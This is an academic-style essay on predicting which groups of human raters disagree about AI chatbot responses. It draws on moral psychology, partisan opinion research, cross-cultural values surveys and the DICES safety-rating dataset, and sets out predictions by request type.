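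Disagreement may also depend on whether people rate items one at a time or choose between them. In an earlier study, 416 young American adults rated similar acts one at a time, and their views on purity violations did vary with their politics. Since a person's general strictness affects ratings but not choices, value differences could appear in ratings of harm but not in choices between responses.

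### Predictions for request types

The expected effects are modest. Suppose raters' authority scores correlate at 0.5 with their ratings of requests about authority, which would be high for a questionnaire. If politics affects the ratings only through those scores, it will correlate with the ratings at about 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.19 and explain about 4% of the variance. The same calculation for religion and purity gives about 12%. Both figures are far below the 36% in the earlier example of secular and religious raters.

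The predictions below are therefore about which request types show larger gaps than others. They assume an analysis that adjusts for rater leniency and includes enough raters to distinguish a real gap from chance.

| Request type and example | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content: an explicit story about two consenting adults | Religious and secular raters disagree, and party matters less | Religion explains no more of the disagreement than it does for requests about violence |
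| Religion: a joke about a saint | Devout raters object more than others do | Believers and nonbelievers make the same choices |
| Bodily taboo: cooking a dead pet | Raters divide by religion and social class, even if the prompt rules out injury | The gap closes once the prompt rules out injury |
| Authority: a teenager wants help defying a school rule | Conservative and religious raters favour responses that support the rule | Support for the rule doesn't vary with politics or religion |
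| Group loyalty: a mocking version of the national anthem | Conservative and religious raters object more | Gaps are no larger than for requests about cheating |
| Plain physical harm: poisoning a neighbour | Nearly everyone prefers a refusal, and groups differ little | Group gaps are as large as for sexual content |
| Cheating: an essay to hand in as one's own | Groups differ little | Group gaps are as large as for authority or loyalty |

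The prediction about religion is the least direct, because the theory has no separate foundation for it. A joke about a saint might offend a believer's sense of the sacred, their loyalty to a community or both. The authority prediction has some support from the 1993 interviews, which included a story about a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule. Low-status adults were 27 points more likely, on average, to say that someone should stop or punish him. The prediction about cheating doesn't extend to requests about who deserves what. If someone asks how to divide a bonus between a fast worker and a slow one, raters on the left should favour equal shares more often than raters on the right.

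Some failed predictions would support the harm account instead of showing that values don't matter. For example, the gap on bodily taboos might close when the prompt rules out injury, or the rabbit snare might produce a large gap, with raters dividing according to how much they think rabbits suffer.

### Moral conviction

Group differences do not show how firmly an individual rater holds a view. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators study what they call moral conviction, the extent to which a person experiences an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. They measure it by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. Skitka's work suggests that people with strong moral conviction about an issue change their attitudes less over time and are less willing to compromise.

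Conviction concerns a person's view on one issue, while the foundations describe their concerns in general. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues measured the two separately in five studies with 3,327 people to test whether politics alters the link between them. Conviction may be more practical for predicting ratings because a developer can ask about it alongside the rating itself. A foundation score collected when a rater joins a project could be out of date by the time the rater sees a relevant request. In a 2017 study summarised on the website of Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, Smith and colleagues found that individuals' foundation scores varied substantially over time.

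Measuring moral conviction could also test Ghafouri and colleagues' worry that many people improvise their opinions on value-laden questions. Researchers could ask raters twice, a month apart, about the request from the parent who wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay". Those who regard the issue as a core moral matter should mostly give the same answer both times, and the others should change their answers more often. If both groups are equally consistent, moral conviction doesn't help separate structured disagreement from noise.

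Second, raters with strong convictions should be less willing to settle for the template that left the family's belief blank, and many on both sides should rank it last. In the earlier example, all 100 raters put it first or second. If raters with strong convictions like the template as much as everyone else does, then reluctance to compromise in politics doesn't carry over to choices between AI responses. The test also needs a question about whether a chatbot should stay out of the matter, because some raters may have a strong moral conviction that it should.

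## What political psychology predicts

Political scientists have found that many people have no settled opinion on many policies, and a rater with no opinion on an issue can't have a moral conviction about it. They have also found which issues divide people by party and how partisans react to answers meant to be fair to both sides.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Philip Converse's 1964 study, which Ghafouri and colleagues draw on, used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

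Some people may have changed their minds, but gradual change would make old answers worse predictors than recent ones. Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. He concluded that part of the public held fixed opinions throughout, while most other people answered more or less at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin, the share who take the same side twice is:

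s + (1 − s) / 2

A result of 13 in 20 then implies that 30% of people had a fixed opinion. This model almost perfectly fitted one question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people really changed their minds.

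Random answers also shrink the measured gap between parties. Suppose 30% of raters have an opinion on a policy, and the parties are 60 points apart among those raters. If everyone else chooses at random, the gap across all raters is 18 points.

Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. They answered the same questions much more consistently, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

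People also gave steadier answers about school desegregation and fair treatment of Black Americans in employment than about foreign aid, and their party identification was steadier than any of their policy opinions. Converse thought that people who know little about politics can still answer consistently if a question makes clear which familiar group will gain or lose. Raters might therefore start to split by party over a response about an obscure farm bill once the prompt names the party that wrote it.

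In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller gave a more generous explanation of unstable answers, arguing that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A rater who reads about sugar import quotas might think of food prices in one session and struggling farmers in the next.

AI responses complicate this because they bring considerations to mind themselves. A rater who sees the same two responses a month later will read the same arguments again, so ratings may be steadier than survey answers. A one-sided response may even create the opinion the rater then expresses. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters discussed a policy issue with an AI model. Telling the model to argue one side shifted their attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared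 with conversations without that instruction. People with little interest in politics moved no more than others.

Raters with no view on sugar quotas may also choose the shorter or clearer response every time, and a developer could easily mistake that personal taste for a political opinion. A fair test of Converse's finding needs pairs of responses that match in length, format and quality and differ only in the side they take.

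### Issues that follow party lines

Even people with firm opinions don't always agree with their party. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, measured how closely Americans' views on 47 issues followed their party identification between 1972 and 2004. The average correlation was 0.17, so party explained about 3% of the variance in a typical opinion. About two-thirds of the issues had correlations between 0.09 and 0.25. Views on economic issues followed party most closely, and views on foreign policy least. Views on moral issues such as abortion and gay rights correlated more strongly with whether people called themselves liberal or conservative than with their party.

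These correlations rose by about 0.05 per decade, but people's opinions on different issues did not become much more consistent with each other. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that the parties had moved apart and voters had sorted themselves between them. In 2004, about 85% of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance. Consistency may have grown since then. In the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski described his newer work with James Murphy, which found that Americans' positions on different issues increasingly line up with each other.

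Recent surveys show much larger gaps on some issues. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics is widely viewed as a big problem* reports an April 2026 survey that asked Americans which of 13 problems were "very big". The table shows seven of them, with the calculated share of variance that lies between the parties if equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats answer.

| Problem | Republicans who call it very big | Democrats who call it very big | Share of variance between parties |
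|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 14% | 63% | 25% |
| Illegal immigration | 60% | 17% | 20% |
| Gun violence | 27% | 68% | 17% |
| Affordability of health care | 60% | 85% | 8% |
| Violent crime | 55% | 38% | 3% |
| Money in politics | 70% | 79% | 1% |
| Federal budget deficit | 62% | 66% | Under 1% |

People who share a concern may want different policies. Republicans and Democrats worry about the deficit to a similar extent, but they could still disagree over taxes and spending when rating a plan to reduce it. Forecasts should therefore use questions about what people want done, where these exist. For example, Washington University in St. Louis reports that 26% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favour stricter gun laws. Party accounts for 39% of the variance in those answers, more than twice the figure for concern about gun violence.

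The size of a gap can also depend on wording. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases, 36% of Republicans said yes, compared with at least 84% of Democrats in its surveys since 2022. When Gallup asked whether abortion was morally acceptable, the figures were 18% and 73%. In the WashU list, which uses a 2024 poll, 23% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats called themselves "pro-choice". The gap is at least 48 points for legality, 55 for morality and 63 for the label. Some of this variation may come from differences in year and pollster, but the label probably also reminds people which side their party is on.

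Some disputed subjects have not become party issues. Pew Research Center (2026) found in its July report on the midterm elections that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. Raters may therefore disagree strongly about AI regulation without dividing by party. This could change quickly if the parties adopt opposing positions. Federal spending on the environment was among the issues whose link to party grew fastest in Baldassarri and Gelman's data, and climate change had the largest party gap of Pew's 13 problems in 2026. A developer would have to keep its list of partisan issues up to date.

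Raters' opinions on an issue will only partly predict which response they choose, because they also care about accuracy and clarity. Suppose half the raters choose the response that matches their view on abortion, with the 63-point gap between parties given above, and the other half split evenly for reasons unrelated to party. The gap in choices falls to about 31 points, and the share of variance between parties falls from 40% to 10%.

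### Why a balanced answer can look hostile

Training a chatbot to give both sides may not prevent party-linked disagreement about its responses. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports an experiment that suggests why. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Lebanon. Christian militiamen had carried out the killings after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and the coverage dealt largely with Israel's responsibility. Sixty-eight students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

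| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that seemed favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that seemed unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the same programmes favoured its opponents. Vallone and colleagues found two reasons. The groups disagreed about what they had watched, giving different estimates of the favourable and unfavourable references. They also applied different standards of fairness, since the gap in perceived bias remained after the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the programmes contained. Someone who believes the facts clearly favour one side will see an even split as unfair.

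The study shows that the same news coverage can draw opposite complaints from people who all watched it carefully. It can't show that the coverage was balanced. Neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group on every measure, although the better-informed neutral students fell about midway between the two sides.

Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Recruiting better-informed raters might therefore widen the disagreement over a balanced answer. On obscure policies, though, information should make a rater's answers more stable.

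The effect doesn't appear on every political subject. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles after the 1980 election. Neither group tended to see the articles as hostile. Few felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign. Perceived hostility seems to require an issue that people still care about, and perhaps raters already committed to a side.

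Disagreement also depends on how a developer collects ratings. If raters score one balanced answer for bias, committed partisans may give it opposite scores. If they compare two equally balanced answers, the perceived hostility applies to both and largely cancels out, much as rater leniency does. It could still affect a choice between a balanced and a one-sided answer, because partisans who think balance is unfair may prefer the answer that supports their side.

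### Partisans judging AI answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how Americans perceive AI answers to political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They judged political slant, which is not the same as preference.

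Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the slant in AI models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. In one example, an Alibaba model answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

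This differs from the Beirut study, in which the two sides disagreed about the direction of the bias. If Democrats had reacted like Vallone's partisans, they would have said that the answers leaned right. One explanation is that many answers leaned left by enough for Democrats to notice. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *IssueBench*. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a subset of 20 issues, and all eight were much closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Another explanation is that most of the 10,007 participants were not committed enough to see the answers as biased against their side. A broad sample of Americans probably resembles Vallone's lukewarm voters more than it resembles the members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations whom he and his colleagues recruited.

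Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. One neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments for and against the death penalty, along with the fact that states remain divided on it. Participants saw less bias in neutral answers, rated them higher in quality, and were more willing to consider using a model that gave them. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Neutrality therefore reduced disagreement over these answers, at least among ordinary Americans.

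The same team repeated the study with models available in late summer 2025, and Hall described the results in *AI’s Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw it in three of the five major models. Each party's supporters gave higher ratings to answers slanted toward their own party than the other party's supporters did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant.

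This suggests that raters from different parties will often agree when choosing between a balanced answer and a one-sided one, but will disagree when both answers are one-sided. However, the result may overstate the appeal of balance. If the same person judged both slant and quality, they could have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

The study also covered questions that depend mostly on values. Hall points out that people may see bias in an answer that simply states facts, and the team planned to test this. Party gaps could therefore be larger for a question about the causes of climate change than for one about the death penalty, because an accurate answer can't always give both sides equal weight.

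Preference datasets may also hide party differences when the responses being compared take the same side. Röttger and colleagues built prompts on 212 political issues and found that every model took a consistent stance, which could be neutral, on at least 70% of them. The models' stances were very similar on most issues. If two models write in favour of a policy, an opponent has to choose between two responses they dislike and may pick the better-written one. A small party gap in that dataset would not show that the parties agree. To measure the disagreement, developers need to include responses that take different sides.

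What people know about the source can also matter. In a survey experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Raters who can see which company produced a response may similarly judge the company's reputation along with the text, so the predictions below assume that raters can't see the company.

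DiGiuseppe and Robison studied Americans, as did Westwood's team, so their results may not hold elsewhere. Aldahoul and colleagues list studies of models' political leanings in Brazil, China, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but those studies measure what the models say, not how local partisans rate it. A British or Brazilian forecast would need its own list of partisan issues. In a country with many parties, a left–right scale might predict disagreement better than party does.

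### Predictions for political and everyday requests

Moral foundations questionnaires suggested modest political differences on many kinds of moral content. Surveys of policy opinion support a narrower prediction of large party gaps on a few well-known issues and small gaps on most others.

| Request and pair of responses | Gap between parties | Choices a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on gun laws: one for stricter laws, one against | Large, with Democrats favouring stricter laws | Mostly the same |
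| Essay on gun laws: one balanced, one for stricter laws | Small, since most people in both parties choose balance | Mostly the same, except among people torn between balance and their own side |
| Essay on regulating AI: one for stricter rules, one against | Small | Steady among people who follow the subject |
| Essay on sugar import quotas: one for, one against, in matching style | Close to zero | Often different |
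| The same essay, when the prompt says which party supports the quotas | Moderate | Steadier than without the party's name |
| Lentil soup recipe: one short, one long | Close to zero | Steady among people with a firm taste for short or long answers |

The comparison between gun laws and sugar quotas is the main test. If party explains as much of the disagreement about sugar as about guns, surveys of party alignment predict AI ratings poorly. If party gaps differ as expected but raters repeat their choices about sugar just as often as their choices about guns, Converse's finding doesn't apply to these ratings. In that case, raters may be forming real opinions from the responses, or the responses may differ in some quality that the researchers failed to match.

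A party gap as large on the soup recipe as on gun laws would be more awkward. Party also correlates with age, education and where people live, so researchers would need to check whether one of these explained the gap before calling either disagreement political.

To test for perceived hostility, researchers could use a separate question that asks raters to score one balanced answer about gun laws from "biased against stricter laws" to "biased in favour of them". They should also ask how much raters know and care about the issue. Committed supporters and opponents of stricter laws should each rate the answer as biased against their side, while people with weaker views should place it near the middle. If committed raters on both sides also call it fair, balanced answers reduce partisan disagreement more than the Beirut study suggests.

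## What cross-cultural surveys predict

Most of the research on partisan raters comes from the United States, so a company whose raters live in Brazil, Egypt and Japan needs another way to forecast where they will differ. The obvious source of data is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks Europeans many of the same questions.

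*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) turned the two surveys into synthetic preference data for training AI models. According to the paper, trained interviewers ask people a standard set of questions face to face, translated into widely spoken languages. Each country draws a nationally representative sample, typically of at least 1,200 people, and the combined data covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Developers can rarely recruit raters this way. For example, when Agarwal and colleagues wanted people to judge their models' responses, the crowdsourcing platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

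### Two axes from ten questions

In 2000, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker summarised the differences between countries on two axes. Researchers now call these the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, after Inglehart and his later co-author Christian Welzel. The axes came from ten questions, including these five:

| Question | Possible answers | Axis |
|---|---|---|
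| How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Traditional versus secular-rational |
| Can abortion be justified? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Traditional versus secular-rational |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five from a list that includes obedience and independence | Traditional versus secular-rational |
| Can homosexuality be justified? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Survival versus self-expression |
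| Can you trust most people? | Yes, or you need to be very careful | Survival versus self-expression |

The other five concern national pride, respect for authority, happiness, signing petitions, and whether people put economic and physical security ahead of having a say in decisions.

Inglehart and Baker averaged each country's answers and looked at which averages rose and fell together. In countries where more people say that God is very important, more people also tend to reject abortion and want obedient children. Using factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying scores, they found that two scores captured about 70% of the variation between countries on the ten questions. Sweden is secular and near the self-expression end, while Russia is also fairly secular but much closer to the survival end.

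Because the method starts from averages, it can make individuals look more consistent than they are. Suppose 20% of the variance in answers to each of two questions lies between countries. The country averages correlate at 0.8, but among people in the same country the answers correlate at only 0.1. Across everyone in the survey, the correlation is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The map of countries would show a clear pattern, but knowing a rater's answer to one question would be little help in predicting their answer to the other.

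### Schwartz's ten values

Another approach starts from people's general goals instead of their views on particular issues. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) distinguishes ten types of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. Some of these conflict. Wanting novelty and independence makes it harder to put safety and custom first, and wanting status makes it harder to put other people first. The World Values Survey measures the ten values by asking respondents how much they resemble the people in short descriptions, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things.

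If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to play music, a rater who cares most about self-direction should prefer a response that encourages the move, while a rater who cares most about security should prefer a response that asks about savings. These two raters could easily come from the same country. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found widespread agreement between nations on how to rank ten basic values, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually at the top and power near the bottom.

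### How much variation lies between countries

Researchers measure the role of country by the share of variance that lies between countries, as in the earlier example of secular and religious raters.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared value priorities across countries in three large datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them.

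General goals may be the wrong place to look for cultural differences. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, compared 281 survey items from measures of nearly 50 traits and beliefs. They collected answers online from 8,883 people in 33 countries, almost all of them students, and used 30 of those countries in the main analysis. The table shows the average share of variance that was between countries for some of these measures. The last column repeats the calculation after adjusting each person's answers to have the same average and spread, which removes differences in how people use rating scales.

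| Kind of item | Number of items | Share between countries | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and belief | 5 | 34% | 26% |
| Ethnic nationalism | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| Customs, such as drinking and where children sleep | 6 | 22% | 18% |
| Family values | 8 | 16% | 15% |
| Moral foundations | 22 | 12% | 11% |
| Schwartz's values | 10 | 8% | 7% |
| Personality | 40 | 7% | 7% |
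| All items | 281 | 12% | 10% |

Country therefore explains about four times as much of the variation in religion as in Schwartz's values. It explains an average of 20% of the variation in the four family items about traditional gender roles, or 14% after adjustment. These items included statements that the father should head the family and handle its money.

Some of these figures are more relevant to AI ratings than others. The two items with the highest shares, both 39%, were about how often people pray or attend services, but a person can attend every week and still prefer a chatbot that keeps religion out of its advice. The statement that religion should play the most important role in civil affairs, at 33%, is a closer match. The customs items are a poorer guide because respondents were asked to describe their society rather than judge it. Two Japanese students may agree that mothers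 in Japan sleep beside their small children but disagree about whether mothers should.

Students may also be unusually alike across countries, or unusually divided over religion. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) help to rule this out in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, which analysed 243 variables from the World Values Survey, using representative samples. Country accounted for 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, compared with 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. The order of topics hardly changed when they grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of by country.

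The two studies agree less about the family. Palikot and colleagues found that people almost everywhere consider family important, and that views on gender were fairly similar across countries. This may be because the World Values Survey asks mostly about women's work, education and leadership, while Saucier's items ask who should be in charge at home. Forecasts of large differences between countries are therefore less certain for family roles than for religion or sexuality.

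*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares every pair of 60 countries on 22 measures, calculating how much their distributions of survey answers overlap. The average overlap was 84%. But on the justifiability of homosexuality, abortion and similar personal matters, the lowest overlap between two countries was 6%. The median answer on the ten-point scale was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden.

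Hanel and colleagues also compared people by income, education, gender and age, and found overlaps of 96% or 97%, compared with about 90% for religious denominations. Country separated people more than any other trait they tested, which suggests recording it first. However, they compared only believers of different faiths, such as Catholics with Muslims, so their figure for religion leaves out the gap between religious and nonreligious people, which may well matter more for raters.

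### Are countries moving apart?

A forecast based on old surveys will go wrong if countries' values have since changed. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and found that national values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, despite trade, migration and the internet. The seven values that diverged most were the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive on these questions. The sharpest divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

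Religion may not follow the same trend. In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that values closely tied to individual freedom versus obedience diverged faster, but those closely tied to the sacred versus the secular did not. The gap between countries on requests about sexuality has therefore probably grown since the early surveys, while the gap on religion may simply have stayed large. The regional pattern also matters for recruitment, because adding raters from Denmark to a pool of Swedes will probably add less variety now than it would have in 1981.

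### Habits of answering

Some apparent disagreement between countries comes from response styles, the psychologists' term for habits in how people answer surveys. One is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose people in one country agree that fathers should make the important family decisions, and people in another do not. If the first group also agrees that mothers and fathers should decide together, that suggests acquiescence rather than a difference in values.

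Another response style is a preference for the ends of the scale. Two raters may agree that one response is harmless and another harmful, but the first scores them 2 and 4 for harm while the second scores them 1 and 5. Both raters' scores average 3. If a developer sends only responses scored 5 for expert review, the second rater appears to have found a serious problem that the first one missed.

Subtracting each person's average, as with the moral foundations scores, corrects for acquiescence but not for the second habit, so Saucier and colleagues also equalised the spread of each person's answers. Their adjustment reduced the country share for religion by about a quarter and the share for gender roles by nearly a third. They think it removes too much, because some people really do agree with more of the statements on a given list. The adjustment can also reveal differences. It raised the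 country share from 19% to 24% on whether people in the respondent's society drink alcohol often and sometimes heavily.

Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids most of this problem, just as it avoids rater leniency. If a gap between countries appears in harm scores but disappears when the same raters choose between responses, it probably reflects a response style, though it could reflect a real difference in caution.

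### Questions that change meaning

Translation problems are harder to fix. Saucier and colleagues used back-translation, in which a second translator puts the question back into the original language for comparison with the original. This catches wrong words, but even a correct translation can bring different things to mind in different countries. When asked about trust in "most people", people in one country might think of strangers, while people in another might think of neighbours. In the data that Hanel and colleagues analysed, trust in strangers and trust in familiar people correlated at only 0.35.

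One way to detect a change of meaning is to check whether answers to the same questions are correlated in each country. For example, if people who agree with the statement that women need jobs to be independent also support equal pay in one country, but mostly worry about household income in another, the statement measures different things in the two countries. van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, used this method on European survey questions about family and gender. They found four clusters of countries in which the questions had different meanings, especially the questions about gender roles. Acquiescence explained some of the differences. The problem arose even within Europe, which is another reason for caution about the family forecast.

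Careful preparation doesn't ensure that survey questions mean the same thing in every country. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries* used a survey whose designers had tested the questions in advance and interviewed people about how they understood them. The paper still warns that translation and different readings of the questions may have affected its comparisons between countries.

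Raters judge an AI response's wording as well as its content, which further complicates comparisons between countries. If a response about marriage reads naturally in English but stiffly in Arabic, Egyptian raters may reject it for its style. Developers could ask bilingual raters to judge both versions a few weeks apart. If their choices change with the language, some of the gap between countries comes from the wording rather than the raters' values.

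### Why a country average says little about one rater

Even a real country difference is a weak basis for guessing what one person thinks. Saucier and colleagues report that in Fischer and Schwartz's data, about 30% of the variance in the importance of God lay between countries. Knowing a rater's country would then reduce the typical error in guessing their answer by only about 16%. For Schwartz's values, where 8% of the variance lay between countries, the reduction would be about 4%.

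Suppose one country's average religiosity is a standard deviation above the typical country's and another's is a standard deviation below. If answers follow a normal distribution, a random person from the more religious country will be less religious than a random person from the other about 18% of the time. For a typical item on Schwartz's values, the person from the higher-scoring country will score lower about 34% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate of a coin flip.

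A country's average answer also doesn't show how divided its people are. On a ten-point question about abortion, a country where everyone answers 5 or 6 can have the same average as one where half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 10. A developer could probably manage with a few raters from the first country, but would need many from the second and would need to know which side each was on.

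*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) defends national averages, arguing that culture is collective by definition and that averaging removes random variation between individuals to reveal a nation's central tendencies. This is reasonable for comparing Egypt with Sweden. But averaging also removes the settled views of an Egyptian atheist, which a developer trying to predict structured disagreement wants to keep.

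A person's survey answers can together reveal their country, even though country is a poor predictor of any one answer. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of five countries people came from, using their complete survey answers. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, because many weak clues add up. Suppose two countries each supply half the respondents, and 10% of the variance on every question lies between them. One answer identifies a person's country 63% of the time, and ten unrelated answers identify it 85% of the time. The classifier's accuracy doesn't mean that country predicts how a rater will judge a particular response, because country is only a single clue to that judgment.

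### Predictions for request types

The predictions below assume that raters choose between two equally well-written responses and come from a wide range of countries.

| Request and pair of responses | Difference between countries | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of different faiths ask how to raise their baby: choose one faith, or let the child decide later | Among the largest | Country explains 26% to 34% of variance in answers about religion |
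| A parent wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay": an affirming script or a traditional one | Among the largest, and probably growing | 31% for sexuality; homosexuality is one of the fastest-diverging topics |
| A woman has a job offer in another city and her husband objects: defer to him, or decide as equals | Fairly large, but uncertain | 20% for gender roles in one study, but similar views on gender in another |
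| A teenager dislikes the career her parents chose: follow their wishes, or her own | Moderate | Countries differ on conformity and are diverging on obedience |
| Someone may leave a secure job to play music: encourage it, or advise caution | Small | 8% for Schwartz's values |
| Someone asks whether new technology improves life: a hopeful answer or a wary one | Small | 9% for science and technology |
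| Lentil soup recipe: short or long | Close to zero | None |

Even on religion and sexuality, most disagreement should be between people in the same country. Country will probably explain much less of the disagreement in raters' choices than in survey answers. On the assumptions used earlier for moral foundations, if country explains 30% of the disagreement in a survey, it explains about 8% in the ratings. The ranking of request types by how much country explains is therefore a better test than the size of any one gap. If country explains as much of the disagreement about leaving a job as about raising a child in a faith, these surveys are a poor guide to AI ratings.

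The order of the questions may depend on which countries are included. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which increased the proportion of Western countries, the questions' country shares correlated at only 0.60 with those from the original sample. A pool of American, British and German raters could produce a different ranking from the table's, and probably smaller gaps on sexuality.

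Researchers should also check whether nationality still predicts raters' choices once they account for how religious each rater is. They could compare equally devout raters from Egypt, Brazil and Poland on the question about the baby. If those raters make similar choices, the developer should recruit by religion, and could find much of the relevant disagreement among Brazilian raters alone. If large gaps remain, a few devout Brazilians can't represent devout raters elsewhere.

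## Harm and offence ratings from large panels

Several research teams have asked people with known traits to judge the same conversations, comments or requests, and their results can be used to check some of these predictions. However, almost all of these raters gave scores or labels instead of choosing between two responses, so a group that is simply stricter can look as if it has different values.

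### Labels for an old chatbot

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The chatbot was LaMDA, which Google described in 2022, so its replies are a poor guide to how current models behave, but the ratings can still show which people disagree.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans to judge the 350 conversations in DICES-350, one part of the dataset, and dropped 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving the same answer every time. The remaining 104 each judged every conversation, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's judgement of the conversation counted as "unsafe". About 60% of the combined judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

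Prabhakaran and colleagues used GRASP on these ratings. On their index, a value of 1 means that the group makes no difference.

| Raters | In-group agreement | Index | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials (highest of three age groups) | 0.189 | 1.05 | No |
| Men | 0.187 | 1.07 | No |
| Latine raters (highest of five ethnic groups) | 0.215 | 1.14 | Only before correcting for the number of tests |
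| White men | 0.218 | 1.26 | Yes, even after the correction |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.75 | Only before the correction |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.54 | Only before the correction |

The result for White men comes from nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to these men answering "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe"; the ratio for the whole panel was a little under two to one. The nine men may therefore share a lenient standard more than a view about particular conversations.

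White women agreed with each other less than they agreed with outsiders. White raters as a whole had an index of only 0.91, so a developer who recorded race but not gender would have missed both patterns.

Ethnicity may have mattered more than age because of what the conversations were about. Experts classified nearly 22% of them as racial, compared with 14% as political and 10% as related to gender. But Prabhakaran and colleagues pooled all the topics, so their results can't show whether Black and White raters disagreed more over a racial conversation than over medical advice. Forecasting disagreement by request type requires that comparison.

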